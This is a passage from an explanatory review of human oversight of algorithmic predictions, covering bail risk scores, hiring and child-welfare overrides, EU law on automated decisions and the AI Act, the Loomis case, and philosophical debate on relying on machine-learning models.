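In Dane County, the researchers knew what the PSA would have recommended in every case, although no one let it decide alone. Where the commissioner and the PSA agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. The records show who committed a new crime after getting a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, but nobody knows which of the people given cash bail when the PSA recommended release would have done so if released. The researchers therefore calculated the result under the assumptions most and least favourable to the PSA, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range between them.

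Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. The difference was clear overall, among men, and among non-white defendants, although the formula does not use race. The PSA would not clearly have prevented more releases that ended in a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners were the better choice if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and they did not show the PSA to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. If only violent crimes count, the threshold falls to 0.35.

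These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and commissioners set it for about 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well as a person does. This matters most for violent crime, because only about 5% of defendants went on to commit it, so almost any extra cash bail counts as an error. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and so compared only the rankings. The Wisconsin result is a good reason not to make that county's recommendations binding, but it is much weaker evidence that commissioners predict who is dangerous better than the scores do.

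The same method can test a model that nobody used in the trial. The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners and would have set more unnecessary cash bail. The model was not trained on local outcomes or told how many people to release, so this result is weak evidence of what a newer or specially trained model could do.

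The analysis also covers only interim data, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. It treats cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released, but some of those people would pay the deposit and commit the crime anyway.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues list four before-and-after studies of reforms that included the PSA. Two found that release without a deposit rose, by 20 percentage points in one and 11 in the other, with no change in missed court dates or new crime. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crime from 20% to 15%. The fourth found only a temporary rise in release and a lasting rise in missed court dates. Each reform changed several things at once, so none of these studies can isolate the effect of the score. Dyevre reviews the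 wider literature and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Overrides in hiring and child welfare

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, and those who did so more often hired workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

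The researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work, which would have made the exceptions reasonable. But their result concerns managers' overall records, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made only one or two might have had good reasons.

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from child-welfare screening. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. For each report, a model gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk of events such as the county later placing the child in foster care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that a technical fault had given the model wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

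The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the model since the county introduced it, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they followed a score less often when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look into the family's history, which probably made a badly wrong score seem odd.

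This is evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it does not show that they can tell when a correctly calculated prediction will turn out to be wrong. That is harder because there is no visible error, and it is mostly what the bail judges were trying to do.

### Extra information, other aims and blame

The hotline staff had evidence that did not come from the score. To see whether judges also used such evidence well, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Like the judges in Kleinberg's study, the less successful judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they took into account made their decisions less accurate. The successful judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them. They overrode the score about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records,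 so the difference seems to be how they used facts that the algorithm lacked.

When asked what they considered in setting money bail, the successful judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the less successful judges said they put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more unrelated, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in the rate of missed court dates and new arrests.

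Extra information therefore makes an override useful only if it predicts the outcome, as the broken leg does in Meehl's example. A judge who learns that a defendant's family has just lost its only car has a specific reason to expect a missed court date, but an impression that the defendant is evasive may not predict one.

People sometimes override a prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Young people do reoffend more, but many judges also think youth makes a person less to blame, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. If a legislature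 wants sentences to reflect both blame and the risk of reoffending, such an override may be correct even when the prediction is accurate.

Bail is different because judges in the city Angelova studied may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A judge there who pursues another aim is disregarding the law, even if the aim is sensible. We therefore need to know what an official is supposed to achieve before we can call overriding a prediction a mistake.

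The prospect of blame can change a decision even when the decision-maker's information and aim stay the same. Albright isolated this effect in Kentucky, where judges could see defendants' risk levels before June 2011 and the state added recommendations only later. Lenient bail decisions then rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Because the recommendations were based on the same score, they should have made no difference if judges cared only about what the score predicted.

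Part of the rise could have come from judges who had not looked at the scores until the state required it. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. It also raised the rate of lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognised as low-risk.

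Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Judges may have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted, or followed it because it was the default. Under any of these explanations, an agency can change what officials do by changing the wording on the screen from "moderate risk" to "release recommended", without giving them any new information about the defendant.

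### European law: when a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, treats decisions with a human in charge differently from those without one. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

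The word "solely" appears to exempt almost every system in this section, because a judge, manager or hotline worker makes the final decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities try to close this loophole by requiring that the human involvement be more than a token gesture and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry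 out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would have no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The ruling makes the law depend on how much people actually rely on a prediction, not on who formally decides. That reliance is hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The score changed few decisions if staff would have refused 90 of those applicants after reading the application alone, but most decisions if they would have refused 40. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases, and the court did not say what evidence would distinguish them. A bank could find out which case applies by having staff assess a random sample of applications before they see the score.

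### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates human oversight more directly. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

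Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That year, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Few laws name a psychological bias, as this one does, and the experiments suggest that naming it will not do much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their computer aid made mistakes, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing about the bias also doesn't show a manager which of today's 50 scores is wrong. The duties on competence and authority look more useful, because the hotline staff who resisted faulty scores had both relevant evidence and some power to act on it. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, Article 14 requires two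 people to verify the result separately. This is closer to the arrangements that worked in experiments, provided the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

### Loomis and the warning label

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The leading case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that using the scores in sentencing violated his right to due process, because the company that sells COMPAS keeps the program's workings secret, and because the scores describe groups, not individuals, and take sex into account.

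The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in a sentence. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report containing the score must include a written warning. The warning states, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that researchers have questioned in some studies whether COMPAS wrongly rates minority offenders as high-risk more often.

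A judge who reads this warning learns that the score may be wrong but not by how much or in which direction. If the score is 8 out of 10, the judge could treat it as a 6, ignore it or follow it. Each choice would comply with the ruling as long as other reasons supported the sentence, and such reasons are usually easy to find. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, argues that the debate over whether risk scores are valid or biased has neglected how judges use them in practice. American courts have few detailed rules about that use.

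### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from a model, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can notice and correct a model's errors, but Green argues that people mostly can't. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because they let a government adopt a flawed model on the ground that a human will catch its mistakes, and then blame that human for any that get through.

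The bail studies give the first objection considerable support. In the city Angelova studied, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, commissioners who saw the recommendations showed no clear skill at choosing which to reject.

One reply is that people are good at catching some errors. The hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted scores that a technical fault had corrupted, while an automatic system would have acted on all of them. A person who knows the case is a reasonable safeguard against a missing record, a mistaken identity or a broken data feed. But this supports a narrower rule than those Green criticises, because the ability to spot malfunctions is no reason to think staff will correct ordinary mistakes.

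Another reply is that a model without human oversight is flawed too. The PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did. Green would agree, since the proposal keeps people involved. It would require an agency to justify using a model at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the model. On this view, a county should have to gather evidence like the Wisconsin trial first.

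Defenders of the rules can also argue that oversight serves purposes other than accuracy. A named official, unlike a formula, can hear an appeal, give reasons and answer for the result. These are real benefits, but they depend on what the official does after someone complains, so they do not require the official to review every prediction beforehand. An official who approves 200 scores a day has little time to review predictions or handle complaints. The right under Article 22 to contest a decision protects these benefits more directly than a general duty to supervise.

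The strongest reply to the objection is that judges vary in skill. A few judges improved on the algorithm, and a law that made its recommendations binding would lose what they add. Angelova and colleagues suggest training the other judges to use the same kinds of information as those few, or restricting overrides by judges who do badly. Either would require courts to record how each judge's overrides turn out. None of the rules described here requires such a record, but without one neither a court nor a defendant can tell whether a judge is correcting the model's errors or adding to them.

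## Is a good track record enough to justify reliance?

A court that recorded the outcomes of its judges' overrides might find that a risk model predicts better than most of the judges. It would then have to decide whether a good record is reason enough to rely on the model, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Philosophers have approached this question by asking what makes a belief justified.

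### Beliefs from a reliable process

Reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes an expert birdwatcher and a novice who both correctly identify a rare flycatcher. The novice guessed, so only the expert's belief is justified, even if she can't explain how she recognised the bird. By the same reasoning, a hospital can be justified in believing a model's predictions without understanding the model. Smart and colleagues think most people who use machine learning already reason this way, knowingly or not.

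A model can pass a test for bad reasons, so a good test result is obvious but imperfect evidence of reliability. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 ID photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody should believe its classifications anyway, because laws and social conditions determine who counts as a criminal and the network used no existing knowledge about crime.

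Durán's own theory, computational reliabilism, therefore takes account of more than test scores. It also considers how developers collected data and handled errors, among other technical work, whether the model draws on established knowledge and expert advice, and whether other researchers have examined and accepted its results. Durán gives BenevolentAI as an example of a system that meets these criteria well. In 2020, researchers used it to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19, based on known links between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then warned that the drug could expose some patients to other infections, and the debate helped establish when people should accept the system's suggestion.

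None of these checks requires seeing inside the model. They also cover more than its past record, because Durán defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases. A system can have that tendency in one place but not in another. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgement.

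Durán admits that the theory does not settle how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. It gives no clear answer, for example, to a hospital whose model predicts biopsy results well but in a way no specialist can make sense of. The face classifier example suggests that the other indicators matter most when the labels are doubtful, because high accuracy then means only that the model agrees with those labels. A biopsy is a much better standard, so the hospital has more reason to rely on its model's accuracy.

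### The right answer for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable model may not give its users knowledge. One example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it learned to use irrelevant differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Even if the model is usually right, a doctor who believes a correct result from it has a true belief only by luck, like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it shows the right time.

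Vandenburgh uses a condition that philosophers call safety to explain the problem. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The doctor's belief is unsafe if the model would have given the same result for a healthy patient in the same position. Vandenburgh holds that people need knowledge before they may stop investigating and act, so they should not trust a model that gives them a high proportion of true beliefs but not knowledge.

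This standard is too strict for many decisions. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the probability of disease is above 10% needs a calibrated probability, but doesn't need to know or even believe that the patient is ill. Vandenburgh's argument is about trust in the sense of treating a model's output as sufficient for belief, so it is a better objection to treating a prediction as conclusive than to using it as evidence.

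Reliabilists can also account for some of Vandenburgh's cases by measuring reliability more locally. Suppose a model mistakes SARS for COVID-19. At a hospital where SARS is rare, 990 of every 1,000 patients it flags might have COVID-19, but at a second hospital with a SARS outbreak, only 600 might. Vandenburgh says that even the correct diagnoses at the second hospital are unsafe. A reliabilist can explain the problem by saying that a positive result there is only 60% reliable.

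It is hard to choose which cases to count in a model's track record, a problem that the philosopher Buijsman raises about machine learning in particular. A doctor could look at the model's record with all patients, with this hospital's patients, or only with patients of the same age and symptoms. A narrower group is more relevant but provides less evidence. If the model was right about 18 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

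Asking what would make a model fail can reveal problems that its track record does not. Vandenburgh describes researchers who combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients' X-rays and found that a model did worse on these artificial images. A hospital that knows backgrounds affect the model's predictions can watch for changes in how staff position patients, instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

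### Errors no expert would make

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still make very different mistakes. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) define a strange error as one that results from something in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that seems wildly wrong to anyone who knows the right answer. They borrow the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of a man called Roger who labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified.

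Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 990. If the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, a simple reliabilist would say the AI's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that this ignores what the errors are like. We can usually ignore differences in the kind of error when we compare two doctors, since people tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. But if the AI's errors did more than five times as much harm on average as the oncologist's, its 10 errors would do more damage than the oncologist's 50.

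A hospital can allow for this by recording how much harm each error does as well as how many errors there are. Strange errors are therefore a reason to keep a better record rather than ignore it. But testing can still miss rare errors. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose errors never exceed a fixed degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite test can prove a model meets this condition, and that applying it could require replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one. Ordinary errors might then harm more patients than the replacement saved from strange ones.

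Human review catches only some strange errors. Anyone looking at a cube can see that a model is wrong to label it a hippopotamus. But if a model diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour, the doctor may not notice the mistake, because it looks absurd only to someone who already knows about the tumour.

### Neither instrument nor expert

People rely on thermometers and specialists without checking every answer. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that neither kind of reliance explains why scientists can rely on a deep learning model, which is a neural network with many layers.

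A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. People could rely on it before they understood why mercury expands, just as astronomers relied on telescopes before they had a good theory of lenses. A machine learning model calculates its answer, so it is more like a computer simulation than like either instrument. But scientists know which principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold, whereas nobody can state the general rules that a large neural network has learned.

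Experts can give reasons that other experts can check. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because somebody has examined the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that such a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Nobody can examine the reasons for a deep learning model's answer, if there are any.

Duede thinks a good track record alone can't justify relying on a model, partly because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. But scientists are starting to study models by observation and experiment, as they study nature, and Duede regards this as a new way to justify reliance.

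The missing reasons matter more in science than in many everyday decisions, because a scientist may use a model to make a claim that nobody can check in any other way. By contrast, a hospital that later receives biopsy results can keep checking its model against them and stop using the model if its accuracy falls. Human experts don't always have reasons that others can examine either, as the birdwatcher shows.

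### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Even if a model's record justifies relying on it, a doctor still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. The argument for preemption is that if the authority is right more often than you are, you will do worse by sometimes following your own judgment instead. The rival view is that the authority's verdict is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else you know.

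The two rules can lead to the same decision with different degrees of confidence. In the chemotherapy example, suppose the oncologist and the AI err independently. They then disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the AI is right in 84% of those. Under both rules, the oncologist should follow the AI. But an oncologist who discards her own opinion will be 99% confident, while one who treats the disagreement as evidence will be only 84% confident and may order another test.

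The rules lead to different decisions when the doctor has information the model wasn't given. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of having a blood clot in the lung, and 100 of them have one. A missed clot is four times as bad as a needless scan, so doctors should order a scan if the chance is above 20%. The model's inputs don't include leg swelling, which can be a sign of a clot. Of the 130 patients with a swollen leg, 40 (31%) have a clot.

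Under preemption, the doctor scans nobody. A doctor who weighs all the evidence correctly scans the 130 patients with swollen legs. Now imagine a third doctor, who also scans half of the others because they are short of breath. The model has already taken breathlessness into account, so these patients are no more likely to have a clot than the rest. Counting a needless scan as 1 and a missed clot as 4 gives these results:

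| Doctor | Needless scans | Missed clots | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model alone | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Adds only the swollen leg | 90 | 60 | 330 |
| Also counts breathlessness again | 495 | 30 | 615 |

Weighing all the evidence is the better rule for someone who can do it well. The third doctor would do better to follow the model alone, even though that means ignoring a useful symptom. The chest radiologists counted the same evidence twice, which suggests that professionals are at real risk of weighing evidence badly.

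A compromise is to let the model's prediction replace people's own judgment only on the factors it already includes. Researchers encouraged people to do this in one of the demand-forecasting experiments. The doctor would then ignore breathlessness, which the model includes, but act on the swollen leg, which it doesn't.

### Reliance without trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliance is not enough in science, because scientists can't check everything their colleagues do and have to trust them to be honest and careful. Koskinen uses "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See do. Unlike reliance, trust in this sense can be betrayed and not just disappointed, so we can trust only someone who can take responsibility.

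People who cross a bridge rely on the bridge but trust its engineers, who understand it and can answer for it. The same is true of ordinary instruments. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands a complex neural network, so nobody can take full responsibility for how it works. Koskinen says that an earlier version of computational reliabilism, by Durán and a colleague, describes well how scientists use such systems but does not address this problem.

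People can, however, take responsibility for testing a model they don't understand. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model in Michigan could show that it missed most patients with sepsis without explaining its calculations. Doctors who read the study trust the researchers to have counted honestly. Such testing falls short of what Koskinen asks for, because a tester can't answer for a value judgement in the model that nobody has noticed. But it may be enough when people can check the outcomes and someone is accountable for checking them.

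Reliance can also leave a professional unable to disagree. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) argues that dependence becomes harmful when clinicians can't assess a model's output on the spot and are therefore morally obliged to follow it. Suppose a model tells a doctor on a night shift to give a risky drug within minutes. She has doubts but no time to investigate them. If she refused and the patient died, she couldn't adequately justify her decision, so she has to comply.

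Complying may still give this patient the best chance, which is why preemption supports it. The danger is greater for later patients, because the hospital may be slow to notice that the model's recommendations have become worse if nobody can question them. Pozzi and colleagues look to the design of the clinical workplace for a solution. A hospital could, for example, provide a quick second test or have a colleague review such recommendations the next day.

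### Statistics about a group, decisions about a person

Patients usually want the most accurate diagnosis, but a defendant may object to a prediction even if it is accurate. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but argue that it isn't enough to justify using the output to make a decision with serious consequences for someone. That person must also be able to contest the decision, present facts that could change it, and hold somebody accountable. A prisoner can't tell a risk model about extenuating circumstances. They therefore want organisations that use a model's output to add human procedures that meet these requirements.

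These requirements apply more to the organisation than to the model, since a court that uses a risk score can still hear the defendant's objections. But Smart and colleagues also raise an objection that an appeal can't resolve. They argue, much as Allport did, that a model can show how many of 10,000 similar prisoners were arrested again but not why this particular prisoner is likely to be.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in court cases. In a standard example, which Vandenburgh also uses, a bus causes a crash and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Most people think a court should not hold the company liable. Yet many would accept the word of an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time, although the chance of a mistake seems to be the same.

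One explanation is that the witness's report depends on which bus was there, while the company's share of the buses would be 80% whoever caused the crash. Another is that if courts went by market share, companies would have less incentive to drive safely, because Blue Bus would pay for every unexplained crash and its competitors for none, however carefully their drivers drove.

Bail is different because it concerns what a defendant will do, which no one can have witnessed. A judge who thinks a defendant looks unreliable is also generalising from other people, usually without saying which people or what they have in common. A formula makes the generalisation more explicit, so others can test it and object to the facts it uses.

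The objection is still a good one against using some of those facts. A score based on a defendant's own missed court dates at least reflects something the defendant did, while a score based on the defendant's neighbourhood makes them bear the consequences of other people's behaviour. Even if the two scores were equally accurate, the defendant would have a stronger complaint against the second.

### The case against predictive optimisation

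In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly against predictive optimisation, which is their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them from those predictions. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts whether each applicant will have an accident. Wealth and neighbourhood are good predictors, so the state refuses poorer teenagers more often. Families move to wealthier areas to improve their children's scores, and rejected applicants can't find out why they were refused.

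Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible real-world uses of predictive models in decisions, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and the child-welfare model in Allegheny County. They raise seven objections, including that models predict proxies for the outcomes of interest and that they fail when populations change. They argue that these problems undermine developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that redesigning the systems can't easily fix the problems.

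One objection is that an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Two students may each have an 80% chance of dropping out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring may help the first student but not the second. A college that offers tutoring to the students with the highest predicted risk will waste some of it, even if the predictions are accurate.

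Another objection concerns fairness between groups. Suppose a score is calibrated, so that 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, people with a high score | 20, or 33% | 8, or 11% |

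People with high scores reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to receive a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be calibrated for both and also have equal false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing between such standards is a political question that developers should not settle alone.

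People also respond to being scored. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients whom a model predicted would live longest after a transplant. This would have favored patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, weakening people's incentive to look after their kidneys, which was one reason the proposal was rejected.

Providing a proper way to appeal is also difficult, because explaining decisions and reviewing complaints takes time that the model was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues thought that none of the eight systems offered enough opportunity to contest its results.

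Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation should be presumed illegitimate until its developers and users answer the objections. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". They checked each objection against each system, and 34 of the 56 results rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to make companies disclose more but doesn't show that every system has every flaw.

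Many of the objections apply to human judgement too. A judge with calibrated estimates would also give harmless people in group A high estimates more often, but nobody would notice if the judge never wrote the estimates down. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that formal models make discrimination easier to see. But they argue that people can reconsider what is fair as they decide, while a model applies one definition to everyone. This helps only if people do reconsider, and a judge with a few minutes for each case may not.

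Comparing predictions only with human judgement leaves out other options. Wang and colleagues suggest simple public rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A college that can't tell which of 500 qualified applicants will do best would lose little accuracy by choosing 100 of them at random, and rejected applicants would know that nobody had judged them inferior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery may be unsuitable for setting bail, where equal treatment matters more. They also accept that a flawed model might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. They think the burden of proof should be lighter when little is at stake, such as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.
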